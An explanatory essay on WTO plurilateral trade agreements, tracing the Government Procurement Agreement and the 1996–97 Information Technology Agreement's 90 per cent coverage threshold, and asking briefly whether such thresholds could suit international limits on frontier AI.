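# Critical-mass plurilateral agreements in world trade, and whether their coverage thresholds could suit limits on AI

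## How world trade rules let some members go further than others

A plurilateral agreement is a trade agreement among only some members of the World Trade Organization (WTO). A critical-mass agreement is a plurilateral agreement that takes effect only when its participants account for a set share of world trade in the goods or services concerned. This share, called the coverage threshold, is usually 80 per cent or more. The agreement's benefits go to every WTO member, including those that never joined it. The best-known example is the Information Technology Agreement of 1996, in which a group of governments agreed to abolish import duties on computers, semiconductors, telephones and similar products.

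Groups of members make such deals because the full membership seldom agrees on new rules. The WTO has had 166 members since Comoros and Timor-Leste joined in 2024, and they account for 98 per cent of world trade, according to the European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2024). In *Plurilateral Agreements and the future of WTO Trade Negotiations*, published by Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), the trade adviser Isaac Ouro-Nimini Hansen calls the members' failure to agree perhaps the WTO's main problem and recommends plurilateral agreements as a complement to those among all members.

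Limits on frontier AI (the most capable AI models at a given time) would raise a related difficulty, because only a few states can build such models and each may prefer that the others hold back first. Could a coverage threshold keep the limits from binding any state until those few have joined?

### Four rules

Four rules determine what a group of WTO members can do without the rest: consensus, most-favoured-nation treatment, binding schedules and a list known as Annex 4. All four fall under the WTO's founding treaty, the *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization*, which governments signed at Marrakesh in April 1994.

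Members take decisions by consensus, which means that no member present at the meeting formally objects. A member that is silent or absent therefore does not block a decision, but a single objection does, even from the smallest member. If consensus fails, the rules allow a vote in which each member has one vote and a majority of the votes cast normally decides. In practice members do not vote, as EPRS notes. Australia has recently argued that members can already lawfully vote when consensus fails, without changing the treaty, according to *Reform Proposals on Decision-Making at the WTO* (Naidu, 2026), a survey for the South Centre, a think tank of developing-country governments.

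Under the most-favoured-nation (MFN) rule, a WTO member that gives a trade advantage to one member must give it to all of them. If Japan charges a 5 per cent tariff on bicycles from one member, it may not charge 8 per cent on the same bicycles from another. The rule covers goods, services and intellectual property, with some exceptions.

A schedule is a member's own list of binding commitments. For goods, it sets the highest duty the member may charge on each product, and for services, it lists which markets the member opens to foreign suppliers and on what terms. A government that lowers a duty without changing its schedule can raise it again the next year, but once the lower rate is in the schedule, every other member can enforce it. Because each schedule belongs to one member, several members can improve theirs together without the rest signing anything.

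Annex 4 is the part of the Marrakesh treaty that lists plurilateral agreements. An agreement on that list belongs to WTO law, but only for the members that have accepted it; for everyone else it creates neither obligations nor rights. It is thus a lawful exception to MFN treatment. The original list had four entries, covering civil aircraft, government procurement, dairy products and bovine meat, and only aircraft and procurement remain. To add another, the members' ministers must decide "exclusively by consensus", in the words of Article X:9 of the Marrakesh Agreement. The word "exclusively" closes off the vote that is at least theoretically available elsewhere. (Removing an agreement from the list is easier: the parties have to ask for it, but the treaty does not insist on consensus.)

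These rules are extremely hard to change. Article X:2 of the same treaty lists the provisions that members can amend only if all of them accept the amendment. The list includes the consensus rule, the main MFN clauses, the article that makes tariff schedules binding, and Article X itself, which contains the Annex 4 rule. Members cannot avoid this requirement by reinterpreting the text. A three-quarters majority can adopt an interpretation, but the treaty forbids using that power to undermine the amendment rules. Argentina and the United States have proposed letting agreements into Annex 4 without full consensus. Naidu concludes that their proposals would need the acceptance of every member, including India, the main defender of the present wording.

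### Why a partial deal attracts free riders

Suppose that four WTO members, A, B, C and D, each charge a 10 per cent duty on imported printers, or $20 on a $200 printer. A, B and C agree to cut the duty to zero. They would probably like to limit the zero rate to one another's printers, but under MFN treatment, once A admits B's printers duty-free, it has to admit D's duty-free too.

D's manufacturers can now sell into three markets without paying duty. D has promised nothing, so it still charges $20 on a printer from A. When A, B and C write the zero rate into their schedules, D also gains a legal right to it and can bring a case if A later puts the duty back. D has broken no rule, but it is a free rider, a state that enjoys an agreement's benefits without taking on its obligations.

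How much this matters depends on D's size. If D makes 3 per cent of the printers that the four countries trade, the others lose little by letting it in. If it makes 40 per cent, much of the new market access goes to a country that made no cut of its own. The other three have also given away the main thing they could have offered D in return for a cut. Their shoppers still get cheaper printers, which is one reason governments sometimes tolerate free riders. A worse problem arises before anyone signs, because A, B and C can each foresee all this. Each might do better in D's position as long as the others go ahead, but if all three reason that way, none of them will make a cut.

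### Three ways for a group to respond

A, B and C can each promise to drop their duty only once the deal covers enough of the world's printer trade. Until then, all the old duties stay. The share that counts as enough is called the critical mass. Adlung and Mamdouh (2017), in *Plurilateral Trade Agreements*, put it at some 80 or 90 per cent of the world market, a level meant to bring in all the major traders and so remove most of the free riding. A small outsider can still free ride, but a large one can't, because the agreement never starts without it.

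Besides the Information Technology Agreement, the two authors count the 1997 services deals on telecommunications and finance as examples. None of these had to be added to Annex 4, because participants could carry out their commitments through their own schedules. Under the WTO's *Ministerial Declaration on Trade in Information Technology Products* (1996), each participant was to write its tariff cuts into its schedule if participants with approximately 90 per cent of world trade in the products had accepted by April 1997.

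The group could also shut D out. A closed agreement reserves its benefits for its parties, so free riding is of little concern and the group can begin at almost any size. The Government Procurement Agreement, for example, gives suppliers from each party access to the other parties' public contracts, and countries outside it have no claim to that access. It has been on the Annex 4 list since the WTO began. Adding a new closed agreement to that list would require the consent of the members it leaves out.

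Adlung and Mamdouh were sceptical of closed agreements for that reason, but others increasingly preferred them because a critical mass of 80 or 90 per cent is so hard to assemble. Supporters conceded that members might use closed agreements for protectionist ends, or that powerful members might use them to get their way. They thought these risks more acceptable than governments giving up on the WTO and signing ever more regional deals. So far, the sceptics have been right about the legal obstacle, at least. In 2024 EPRS counted only the two old agreements in Annex 4, and an attempt to add a third has since failed twice.

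That attempt concerned the Agreement on Electronic Commerce (the E-Commerce Agreement), which takes another approach. Its participants write rules on how governments regulate, and the rules bind only those who accept them. The text, attached to the WTO's *Declaration on Interim Arrangements for the Agreement on Electronic Commerce* (2026), covers matters such as electronic signatures, online customs forms, consumer protection and personal data. Once 45 members have accepted the agreement, it will enter into force for those that have accepted it. In March 2026, its participants decided to go ahead outside Annex 4 for the time being, and other members dispute the legal standing this gives it.

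| Response | Agreement | Entry condition | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait until enough of the trade is inside | Information Technology Agreement | Participants with about 90 per cent of world trade in the products | All WTO members |
| Reserve the benefits | Government Procurement Agreement | No coverage threshold; the agreement has its own terms of entry | Parties only |
| Write rules that bind only those who accept them | E-Commerce Agreement | 45 acceptances | Parties, as of right; outsiders in practice, from some of the rules |

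Much of the literature divides plurilateral agreements into only two types. Adlung and Mamdouh call them "open" and "exclusive", while the Global Solutions Initiative, a policy research network, calls them "inclusive" and "exclusive". Under this division, the E-Commerce Agreement would count as exclusive, like the procurement agreement, because it too gives legal rights only to its parties.

Open and closed agreements are treated separately because a government can turn away a foreign bidder for a contract far more easily than it can confine a change in its general law to certain foreigners. Article 5 of the E-Commerce Agreement, for instance, stops a party from denying a signature legal effect solely because it is electronic, subject to exceptions in that party's own law. A country that rewrites its contract law to comply will probably not keep a second, less favourable law for signatures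 from non-parties. Companies from non-parties then benefit in practice, although their governments could not complain if the benefit were withdrawn. Other benefits of the agreement are easy to withhold. Its ban on customs duties on electronic transmissions covers only transmissions between a person of one party and a person of another. The boundary between open and closed agreements is therefore blurred, and the E-Commerce Agreement contains provisions of both kinds.

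A group that likes none of these options can sign a regional trade agreement, as hundreds of groups have done. WTO law exempts these agreements from MFN treatment on certain conditions. Adlung and Mamdouh object that outsiders have no right to join them later and that their dispute settlement procedures are generally weaker than the WTO's. They cite a study of 226 such agreements, which found that the partners continued to take their disputes to the WTO.

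### Plurilateral does not mean critical mass

"Plurilateral" and "critical mass" mean different things, though people often use them as synonyms. An agreement is plurilateral if only some WTO members belong to it. A critical-mass agreement is a plurilateral agreement that takes effect only once its participants account for a set share of the activity it covers, and that then benefits every WTO member. The Information Technology Agreement meets both definitions, while the Government Procurement Agreement and the E-Commerce Agreement are only plurilateral.

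Officials also use "critical mass" in different senses. The Third World Network, an advocacy group critical of plurilateral negotiations, quotes Australian officials telling a parliamentary committee that the Joint Statement Initiatives "have been called 'critical mass' initiatives". Groups of WTO members have opened these negotiations since 2017 without a mandate from the whole membership. The officials explained the phrase as a sufficient proportion of WTO members agreeing to be bound, which is different from a proportion of trade. The American and Argentine reform proposals use "critical mass" in another sense, as a test for admitting an agreement to Annex 4, whatever the agreement's own text requires before it can take effect.

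The distinction matters most for the entry condition. A count threshold, the more familiar kind, requires a set number of states to ratify, whatever their size. Most amendments to WTO rules take effect when two thirds of the members have accepted them, and the Trade Facilitation Agreement of 2013, a deal among all members on customs procedures, needed the same fraction. The E-Commerce Agreement also has a count threshold, of 45 acceptances, but an acceptance by the European Union counts as 27, one for each of its member states in the WTO.

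The European Union and any eighteen other members could bring the E-Commerce Agreement into force. It could start without China, Japan or the United Kingdom, which are all participants. In June 2026 the full group had 67 members with about 70 per cent of global trade, according to eTrade for all (2026), a partnership of development organisations. That figure covers all trade, not just digital trade, so it is only a rough guide, but it is below the 80 or 90 per cent that critical-mass agreements usually require. Under a 90 per cent coverage threshold on the same measure, the agreement would not begin even if all 67 members ratified it.

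## The Government Procurement Agreement: benefits reserved for parties, 1979 to today

Normal WTO rules let governments prefer domestic suppliers when they make purchases. A health ministry, for example, can turn down a cheap foreign hospital bed and pay more for a local one. *Agreement on Government Procurement*, an online guide from WTO Plurilaterals, explains that this exemption covers purchases at any level of government. Governments that wanted their firms to compete for one another's contracts therefore needed a separate agreement. Because they had no procurement obligations to outsiders, they could keep the agreement's benefits for themselves.

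### From the Tokyo Round codes to Annex 4

The first such agreement came out of the Tokyo Round (1973–1979), a negotiation under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the WTO's predecessor. Earlier rounds had dealt mainly with tariffs, but this one also covered subsidies, product standards, customs valuation and other barriers. The negotiators put many of the results into separate codes, and each government chose which to sign. The procurement code was concluded in 1979 and took effect for its signatories in 1981.

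Because countries could choose which codes to sign, two countries might share rules on subsidies but none on product standards, and many developing countries signed few codes or none. The Uruguay Round (1986–1994), which created the WTO, ended most of this choice. It turned the codes on subsidies, anti-dumping duties, product standards, customs valuation and import licensing into rules that every WTO member had to accept as part of one package.

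Procurement rules stayed optional because many governments wanted to keep using public contracts to support local firms, and they had never promised otherwise. The code's signatories negotiated a successor among themselves, the Government Procurement Agreement, which went into Annex 4, the treaty's list of plurilateral agreements. It extended the rules from goods to services and construction, and to more purchasing bodies. It took effect on 1 January 1996, according to the US International Trade Administration's *Trade Guide* for exporters.

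### How the parties exchange access

Each party to the agreement opens only the government purchasing covered by its schedule. It writes this schedule itself, as WTO members do for tariffs, but only the other parties can enforce it. The schedule names the purchasing bodies covered, with separate lists for central government, lower levels of government and other bodies such as public utilities. Further lists set out the services and construction work covered, according to *Government Procurement Agreement* from the Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR), which negotiates trade deals for the American government. The current version of the agreement also has a list for goods and general notes that contain many of the exceptions.

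Each schedule also sets value thresholds, the contract sizes at which the rules begin to apply. These are unrelated to coverage thresholds. A public purchaser may still favour local firms for contracts below the value threshold. For contracts at or above it, the purchaser normally has to advertise and treat bidders from the other parties no worse than domestic ones. A bidder that thinks the purchaser broke the rules can bring a challenge before a court or review body in the purchaser's country.

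Canada and the United States are an example of how two schedules fit together. The Government of Canada's *Canada’s approach to government procurement in international trade* lists thresholds of C$239,200 for goods and services that federal departments buy, C$653,200 for those that provinces buy, and C$9.2 million for construction. If a listed federal department wants to buy C$300,000 of desks, an American furniture maker can bid on equal terms. If a province wants the same desks, the agreement lets it insist on Canadian ones, because the contract is below the provincial threshold. Both schedules set the same amounts in the International Monetary Fund's unit of account, and each government converts them into its own currency. A Canadian furniture maker gets equivalent access to American federal agencies and to the 37 states on the American list, but the agreement gives it no access to the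 other 13.

Some contracts are excluded whatever their size. The procurement specialist Jean Heilman Grier notes in *Canada Embraces Buy Canadian Procurement Policies* (2026) that Canada leaves out urban rail and other urban transport equipment, along with the iron and steel for such projects. Canada also reserves the right to set contracts aside for small and minority-owned businesses. The American schedule has similar exceptions for small-business contracts and for the buying restrictions that come with federal money for mass transit and highways. Each country can therefore close a subway-car order worth hundreds of millions to the other's factories, even though Canada normally can't do the same with the C$300,000 federal desk order.

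The parties settle these lists by bargaining pair by pair. If one party thinks another offers too little, it can write an exception into its own schedule that withholds some access from that party's suppliers alone. For years, the United States used such an exception to keep Canadian suppliers from claiming access to state contracts, because Canada had not opened its provinces' contracts. In 2010 the two governments agreed to open both. MFN treatment would normally forbid such discrimination in tariffs, but the procurement agreement allows it. Each party can therefore use access to its contracts as a bargaining tool, however few countries have joined.

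### Entry into force and size

The agreement has never had a coverage threshold. For the 1996 version, the signatories fixed a starting date. In March 2012, the parties adopted a revised version with updated procedures and longer lists of open contracts. This version had a count threshold and would take effect once two thirds of the parties had accepted it.

There were 15 parties, counting the European Union as one, so the revision needed ten acceptances. Each acceptance counted equally, whether it came from Liechtenstein or the United States. The parties hoped to have all ten by the WTO's ministerial conference in Bali in December 2013, but only seven had ratified by then, Grier reported on her blog, Djaghe. The revision took effect on 6 April 2014, after the tenth acceptance, according to USTR's *WTO Government Procurement Agreement*. Parties that had not yet accepted it stayed under the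 older text, in Switzerland's case until 2021.

USTR's *2026 Trade Policy Agenda and 2025 Annual Report* (2026) puts the membership at 49 WTO members. The European Union and its 27 member states account for 28. The others are the United States, Japan, the United Kingdom, Canada, South Korea, Australia and 15 smaller economies, among them Singapore, Ukraine and Armenia. The WTO estimates that the parties open contracts worth about $1.7 trillion a year to one another. American commitments cover more than $280 billion a year in federal procurement, according to a presidential memorandum cited in Edwards's *Trump Signs Memo on Canadian Goods in Federal Procurement* (2026).

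These sums measure the contracts foreign firms may bid for, not the contracts they win. It is hard to tell whether membership makes a government buy more from abroad. Countries that join were probably more open to begin with, so simply comparing parties with non-parties would overstate the agreement's effect. Foreign companies also win contracts through local subsidiaries, which statistics can count as domestic purchases. A better test would follow the same purchasing bodies before and after their country joined, or compare contracts just above the value threshold with those just below it.

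That takes good data, which the parties have been slow to publish. In 2014 they set up a work programme on procurement statistics, alongside others on small businesses and sustainable purchasing. By late 2025 these programmes had produced only a handful of published documents, according to *WTO Procurement Agreement*, Grier's review of the year for Djaghe. The loud complaints when a partner shuts out foreign bidders suggest that the access is worth something to exporters, but they don't show how much extra trade it produces.

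### Getting in: China's application since 2007

Any WTO member can join on terms agreed with the existing parties. It applies in writing to the WTO's director-general, who circulates the application to the Committee on Government Procurement, where the parties meet. The applicant must also become an observer to attend the committee's discussions and see the documents, as the WTO explains in its guide to the process. It then offers a draft schedule and negotiates it bilaterally with the parties. They ask the applicant to cover more purchasing bodies or lower its value thresholds, and it makes a new offer.

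Accession can take a long time because a single dissatisfied party can delay it. Costa Rica made what it called its final offer in January 2025, and the parties welcomed it in March, according to ABS News Service's *Costa Rica’s and Albania’s Accessions to the GPA 2012 Edge Closer* (2025). Revised final offers followed in May and June. Albania also circulated its final offer that January. Neither country joined that year, because one party still had concerns about Costa Rica and two had concerns about Albania. The committee's annual report does not describe the concerns.

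China's case is much larger and slower. It applied in 2007 and has revised its offer several times, most recently in 2019. The parties have long wanted it to list more of its state-owned enterprises and local governments. China also insisted on transitional measures, which the agreement reserves for developing countries. In September 2025 it announced that it would seek no new special treatment of this kind in WTO negotiations and indicated that its next procurement offer would reflect this. Grier, writing on Djaghe that December, called the announcement significant. It removes one obstacle but doesn't settle which enterprises and local governments China would list.

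The agreement's parties have traded access among themselves without China. Each side can wait, which helps explain why the talks have lasted so long.

### American threats to withdraw

The United States has come close to leaving. In 2020 the first Trump administration considered withdrawing and notified the WTO that it would remove certain essential medicines from its schedule, as Inside U.S. Trade's *U.S. seeks to cut essential medicines from GPA-covered products at WTO* reported. In April 2025 a trade policy report for Trump recommended renegotiating the agreement and, if that failed, withdrawing. According to Grier's summary on Djaghe, the main complaint in the report was that some parties open their procurement to countries outside the agreement, so American suppliers must compete for access that the agreement was supposed to reserve for them.

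So far the administration has stayed in the agreement and pressed its partners to exclude outsiders. South Korea, Taiwan and North Macedonia have agreed that procurement commitments should benefit countries that have made the same commitments. Switzerland and Liechtenstein said they intended to clarify that countries without a procurement or free trade agreement have no right to equal treatment in the relevant central government contracts. Taiwan also promised to bar central government purchases from ineligible countries where its schedule applies, exempting the poorest countries and some others. Grier noted on Djaghe that none of these deals was in operation by April 2026.

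The worst quarrel has been between two parties to the agreement, Canada and the United States. Ontario banned purchases from the United States in response to American tariffs, and two other provinces restricted American firms. When the United States objected, Canada's federal government replied that the provinces make their own purchasing decisions and that it would pass the objection on to them. Canada then introduced a wider "Buy Canadian" policy. By March 2026 the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom and several other parties had joined the United States in criticising that policy at the WTO, according to The Logic (2026), a Canadian news site.

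In September 2026 Trump ordered officials to begin removing Canadian products from a federal purchasing programme worth more than $50 billion a year, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump orders $50 billion federal contracting block on Canadian goods*. The memorandum he signed that month refers to American commitments under the agreement and requires officials to act within the law, so it is not a withdrawal. But if the ban covers contracts that the American schedule opens to Canada, it would be hard to reconcile with those commitments.

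A party that thinks another has broken its promises can bring a WTO case. The losing government can still appeal to the WTO's Appellate Body, but USTR confirms that the body had no members at the end of 2025, so no one could hear an appeal. Reserving the benefits for parties deals with free riders but does little about a party that wants to keep its access abroad while closing its own market.

### Do outsiders really gain nothing?

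The argument for doing without a coverage threshold in a closed agreement is that outsiders have no legal right to its benefits. In practice some outsiders do benefit, as the Americans complain, and how much depends on each party's own laws. The United States has kept outsiders out since its Trade Agreements Act of 1979, which, with some exemptions, forbids federal agencies to buy from countries without trade agreement obligations. Other parties have been less strict, and may have good reasons, since another bidder can lower the price taxpayers pay. But a firm that can already bid for a party's contracts has less reason to press its own government to join, so this openness probably slows the agreement's growth.

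This access does not create a need for a coverage threshold, however, because each party can withdraw it on its own. Canada began doing so in July 2025 by adopting a policy that lets it exclude suppliers from federal contracts if their countries do not open their procurement to Canada, according to Grier (2025). The printer importers in the earlier example could not withdraw access because they were bound by their tariff schedules.

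The argument therefore holds for benefits that a government can refuse to particular foreigners, and access to public contracts is a clear example. It applies poorly to a lower risk of an AI disaster, because states outside an agreement on frontier AI would also benefit.

### A small and mostly rich membership

The agreement covers 49 of the WTO's 166 members. None is in Africa or South Asia, and the only one in Latin America and the Caribbean is Aruba, which is part of the Kingdom of the Netherlands. The number of parties has risen from 15 to 22 since 2013, but one of the seven new parties, the United Kingdom, was already covered as a member of the European Union. Brazil applied to join in 2020 and withdrew in 2023.

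The way the parties bargain is a major reason for this. A poor country has to open contracts it may want to keep for local firms, in return for the right to bid in rich countries, where few of its companies are ready to compete. The preamble to the WTO's *Revised Agreement on Government Procurement* mentions the needs of developing countries and encouraging more members to join, but the parties have not done much about either. They are supposed to review the provisions for developing countries every five years, and should have begun new negotiations on coverage three years after the 2014 revision, but they have neglected both duties, as Grier noted on Djaghe.

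Interest in the agreement may be widening. Timor-Leste applied in 2025, the first least-developed country to do so, and Tajikistan revived an application that had been dormant for years. Guatemala and Barbados became observers, bringing the total to 38. But observers take on no obligations, and many never apply to join.

The membership looks better when measured in money, because it includes most of the large rich economies. The parties also widened their commitments in the 2012 revision without waiting for anyone else. A small group of big buyers is a reasonable outcome for governments that mainly want contracts for their exporters, and the objection is mostly about who gets left out. That objection is far more serious if an agreement can't work without a particular country. A group that needed China as a member to achieve anything would have achieved nothing with this design in the nearly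 two decades since China applied.

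## The Information Technology Agreement and its 90 per cent condition, 1996–1997

The Information Technology Agreement began as a proposal from American computer makers. It became the first tariff deal for a single industry to set a participation target in advance, according to the International Trade Administration's *History of a Sectoral Initiative*. Governments announced it in December 1996 at the WTO's ministerial conference in Singapore. The signatories accounted for about 83 per cent of world trade in the products it covered, short of the roughly 90 per cent they needed.

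### Earlier deals without a target

The WTO's *15 Years of the Information Technology Agreement* (2012), an official history, traces the idea of a coverage threshold to a 1962 American law, the Trade Expansion Act. The Act let the president offer tariff cuts of up to 50 per cent, and larger cuts on any category of goods in which the United States and what is now the European Union together supplied 80 per cent of world exports. The 80 per cent figure limited what one government could offer and did not determine when an agreement took effect.

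A closer model was the "zero-for-zero" deals of the Uruguay Round, in which each participant abolished its duties on the same group of products. Governments, nearly all of them rich, concluded twelve deals of this or a similar kind in that round, on goods such as steel, pharmaceuticals, beer and toys. They set no target for participation. A government that gave away more than it received in steel could ask for compensation elsewhere in the round, so free riders in any one industry were probably easier to tolerate.

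About fifteen other proposals failed, including an American one for electronics, which European chipmakers opposed. The European Union (which the WTO then called the European Communities) also had relatively high duties on some of the products, and it wanted Japan and the United States to make concessions on other goods in return for its larger cuts. After the round, its duties averaged 10 per cent on semiconductors and were 14 per cent on some chips.

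### Four governments and their industries

The American companies tried again in 1995. Their trade association, the Information Technology Industry Council, proposed what it called the Information Technology Agreement, which would abolish duties on computers, chips and software by 2000. Industry groups in Europe, Japan and Canada joined the campaign. The Clinton administration hesitated because it did not want to antagonise the European Union so soon after the earlier failure, but it adopted the idea that April. Congress had already authorised the president to make the tariff cuts that the United States had proposed during the Uruguay Round, including those on electronics.

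The European Union and Japan at first thought carrying out the Uruguay Round was enough work. Borrus and Cohen (1998), in *Why Now?*, attribute Europe's change of mind to changes in the industry. European electronics firms had come to depend on parts and know-how from Asia. Banks, insurers, carmakers and other large buyers of computers wanted the newest equipment at a reasonable price, wherever it came from. By December 1995, European and American leaders had endorsed the proposed agreement at a summit in Madrid.

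The European Union bargained over dropping its tariffs, although Borrus and Cohen find it hard to identify what it received in return beyond an excuse to do something it already wanted to do. It began talks in February 1996 with the United States, Japan and Canada, its partners in an informal group called the Quad. In April it demanded a place in a semiconductor arrangement between Japan and the United States, negotiations on non-tariff barriers, and compensation in other industries. The talks stopped, and resumed only after the four settled the semiconductor question in August and September.

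The negotiators also had to decide what counted as information technology. They agreed early to leave out consumer electronics, which annoyed the large Asian exporters, but new products made the boundary hard to draw. A personal computer that could receive television signals, for example, might be classified as a computer or a television set. The negotiators listed most products by customs code but described the difficult ones in words, so that these would be duty-free whatever customs code they were given.

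The product list also determined which trade counted towards the 90 per cent. Television sets were not on the list, so a country that mainly traded televisions counted for little in the calculation, and the agreement could start without that country.

According to the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision of 24 March 1997 concerning the elimination of duties* (1997), European governments formally opened negotiations with other countries on 16 November 1996. That left just over three weeks before the Singapore conference began on 9 December. Asia-Pacific leaders endorsed the deal in late November, after Clinton and the Japanese prime minister, Ryutaro Hashimoto, had lobbied for it. The European Union and the United States settled their own differences on 11 December, two days before the conference closed.

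### Paragraph 4, clause by clause

MFN treatment would extend the zero duties to countries outside the agreement, and the European Union in particular insisted on a threshold of about 90 per cent, as the Geneva trade journalist Raghavan (1997) reported in *ITP Pact Nets Less Than 90% 'Threshold'*. The condition, in paragraph 4 of the Annex to the Singapore declaration, is worded more loosely than "90 per cent" suggests.

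Participants were to make the cuts if those representing "approximately 90 per cent of world trade" in the products had notified their acceptance. The Third World Network's *EU, US agree terms of IT pact benefitting them* reports that American and European negotiators had announced a stricter threshold of at least 90 per cent the day before the signing. The final text does not specify whether "trade" means exports, imports or both, but the International Trade Administration describes the measure as the two combined. Counting both gives weight to a country that buys many computers and makes none, which matters because exporters want its market opened.

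The acceptances had to arrive in time for a meeting no later than 1 April 1997. The paragraph does not provide for a second attempt, so a government that held out for better terms risked having no agreement. Under the WTO text, only governments that had sent the others a document setting out their planned tariff changes by 1 March counted as participants, so a government could not wait until the last day to announce its support.

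A footnote requires the WTO Secretariat, the organisation's permanent staff, to make the calculation using the most recent data available at the time of the meeting. Participants therefore could not choose the statistics that suited them. Using recent data also meant that fast-growing traders were counted at close to their actual size.

Besides meeting the 90 per cent condition, participants had to agree on the staging (the timetable of tariff cuts) to their "satisfaction", and paragraph 2 required them to approve one another's documents by consensus. Iceland was too small to stop the agreement by staying out, but once it had joined, it could in principle have blocked the start by refusing to approve another participant's timetable.

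The paragraph also allows for a shortfall. If the share fell "somewhat short of 90 per cent", which is not defined numerically, participants could consider whether the governments that made up "the substantial bulk of their own trade" in the products had joined. Suppose the total came to 87 per cent, but one participant did 95 per cent of its own information technology trade with others inside the agreement. That participant would have had little reason to worry about the missing countries, and the clause allowed it to take this into account.

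The Secretariat supplied the coverage percentage, but the participants, who would have to cut their duties, decided whether the criteria had been met. This made the threshold easier to accept, since nobody could force a participant to start cutting duties because of a disputed statistic. It also meant that the participants could all have agreed to go ahead at a lower figure, say 86 per cent.

### From 83 to 92.5 per cent

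Fourteen governments and customs territories endorsed the declaration on 13 December 1996. They were the Quad, Australia, Hong Kong, Iceland, Indonesia, South Korea, Norway, Singapore, Switzerland, Taiwan and Turkey. The total rises to 29 participants if the European Union's 15 member states are counted individually and Liechtenstein, for which Switzerland signed, is included.

Raghavan reported that on 1 February 1997 the participants were still short of the 90 per cent target. New Zealand and Costa Rica had agreed to join, but neither traded much in these products. Attention was on Malaysia, which had nearly 5.5 per cent of the trade, and Thailand, which had not decided whether to join.

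Both countries submitted draft schedules by 1 March. Two days later the WTO's director-general, Renato Ruggiero, announced that governments with more than 90 per cent of the market had made commitments (WTO, 1997). *IT Accord Now Covers 38 Nations* (Raghavan, 1997) reported that coverage had risen from 83.4 to a little over 92 per cent, and listed the Philippines among the new participants. But the Philippines was not ready when the group took its decision on 26 March. It joined later that year, after the Czech Republic and Slovakia.

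*Elimination of tariffs on computer products by year 2000 agreed* (WTO, 1997) gives the final count as 40 participants with 92.5 per cent of world trade. The eleven newcomers were Costa Rica, the Czech Republic, Estonia, India, Israel, Macau, Malaysia, New Zealand, Romania, Slovakia and Thailand. They differed enormously in size. *The Information Technology Agreement* (Anderson and Mohs, 2010) lists each one's combined exports and imports in the year it joined, except Macau's.

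| Newcomer | Trade in the products, 1997 ($ billion) | Share of the ten newcomers' trade |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | 58.4 | 56% |
| Thailand | 22.4 | 22% |
| Israel | 8.2 | 8% |
| Czech Republic | 5.9 | 6% |
| India | 3.1 | 3% |
| New Zealand | 1.9 | 2% |
| Slovakia, Romania, Estonia and Costa Rica together | 3.8 | 4% |

Malaysia thus contributed more than all the others combined. This agrees with Raghavan's figure, since 5.5 points is a little over half of the rise from 83 to 92.5 per cent. India's entry was politically notable but added only a fraction of a point.

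Without Malaysia the total would have been about 87 per cent. Under a strict 90 per cent rule, Malaysia would therefore have been a pivotal state, one that holds a veto because the threshold cannot be reached without it. The same would have been true of any other participant with more than 2.5 per cent of the trade. In the WTO's 1995 figures for office and telecommunications equipment, a slightly different group of products, Singapore traded more than Malaysia, and South Korea and Taiwan not much less. Including the United States, the European Union and Japan, at least seven governments could each have brought the total below 90 per cent by staying out. The escape clause weakened these vetoes, though nobody can know whether the participants would have accepted 87 per cent.

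Malaysia had its own good reasons to join. Its trade consisted largely of chips that it imported, processed and re-exported, and it was trying to attract American technology companies to a new high-tech corridor. Raghavan pointed out that staying out might have sent those companies the wrong signal. The agreement was worth more to Malaysia than its veto, which is a large part of why the threshold worked here. A pivotal state that expected to lose from the deal would have been much harder to persuade.

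The Quad also wanted China to join the agreement while it was negotiating its entry into the WTO. In 1995 China's trade in office and telecommunications equipment was about half of Malaysia's, and the group reached its target without China. China joined in 2003, when it was a far larger trader.

### What the participants obtained

Borrus and Cohen describe a "rush" to sign once Europe and the United States had a common position, and say each country removed its own protection instead of haggling over every concession. Malaysia's decision to join fits this account, but several governments did haggle over the terms.

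The agreement required much larger tariff cuts from some countries than from others. Before it, India's legal maximum duties on these products averaged 66.4 per cent, Thailand's 30.9 per cent and Turkey's 24.9 per cent, according to Anderson and Mohs. The average for developed countries was 4.9 per cent. Governments often charge less than their maximum, and India's actual duties averaged 36.3 per cent, but cutting them to zero was still a far bigger step than Canada or Japan had to take. These cuts were part of the agreement's attraction for American exporters. Clinton (1997), in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, told his audience that computer tariffs in India and Thailand were eight times the American level.

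Seven participants (Costa Rica, India, Indonesia, South Korea, Malaysia, Taiwan and Thailand) won the right to keep duties on a few products after 2000, but not beyond 2005. Indonesia, South Korea and Taiwan had signed in Singapore, so the extra time did not go only to those who joined late. India, Malaysia and Thailand asked to keep some duties even after 2005, but the other participants refused.

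Requests to change the product list were less successful. Malaysia wanted to add video monitors and cameras, Norway wanted radar and navigation equipment, and Australia wanted copper wire and optical fibre. The Quad feared that any addition would upset the balance it had struck in Singapore, and it offered only a review starting in October 1997. Consumer electronics stayed out of the agreement, and Raghavan (1997), in *IT Accord Tariff Cuts to Begin 1 July*, objected that many developing countries produced and exported these goods. The coverage threshold did not ensure that the choice of products was fair to smaller traders.

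The United States compensated the European Union partly by agreeing that both would abolish their duties on vodka, gin, rum and other white spirits. Like the computer cuts, these applied to imports from all WTO members. Raghavan noted that Caribbean rum producers, who had enjoyed preferential access to both markets, would lose their advantage over competitors. They had no part in the computer deal and were then asking Europe to keep their preferences for another 20 years.

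### How the cuts became binding

The participants spent much of March checking one another's draft schedules. The agreement covered 203 product items, and the Secretariat produced an electronic template to make the comparison manageable. The participants approved the schedules at a meeting on 25–26 March. There were only 25 schedules for the 40 participants because the European Union submitted one for all its members and Switzerland shared one with Liechtenstein.

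The United States entered a reservation about the European Union's schedule, then withdrew it so as not to delay the start of the agreement. The reservation arose from the same complaint as a WTO case it had already brought, which accused the EU of moving network equipment into a customs category with a duty of 7.5 per cent instead of 3.5. If the United States had kept the reservation, the consensus requirement could have blocked the agreement even though it already covered enough trade to meet the 90 per cent condition.

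Twenty-one acceptances had arrived before the meeting, and four more came in during it. The Secretariat calculated that the approved schedules represented more than 92 per cent of world trade, and the participants agreed that the condition was met. Two days earlier, on 24 March, the Council of the European Union had noted that participants with approximately 90 per cent of that trade had accepted, and had approved the other participants' requests on staging. Panama and Poland had sent their documents too late for review. The participants agreed to review them in April and, if they approved them, to treat them as approved in March, according to the WTO's *Agreement on the Implementation of the Ministerial Declaration on Trade* (1997).

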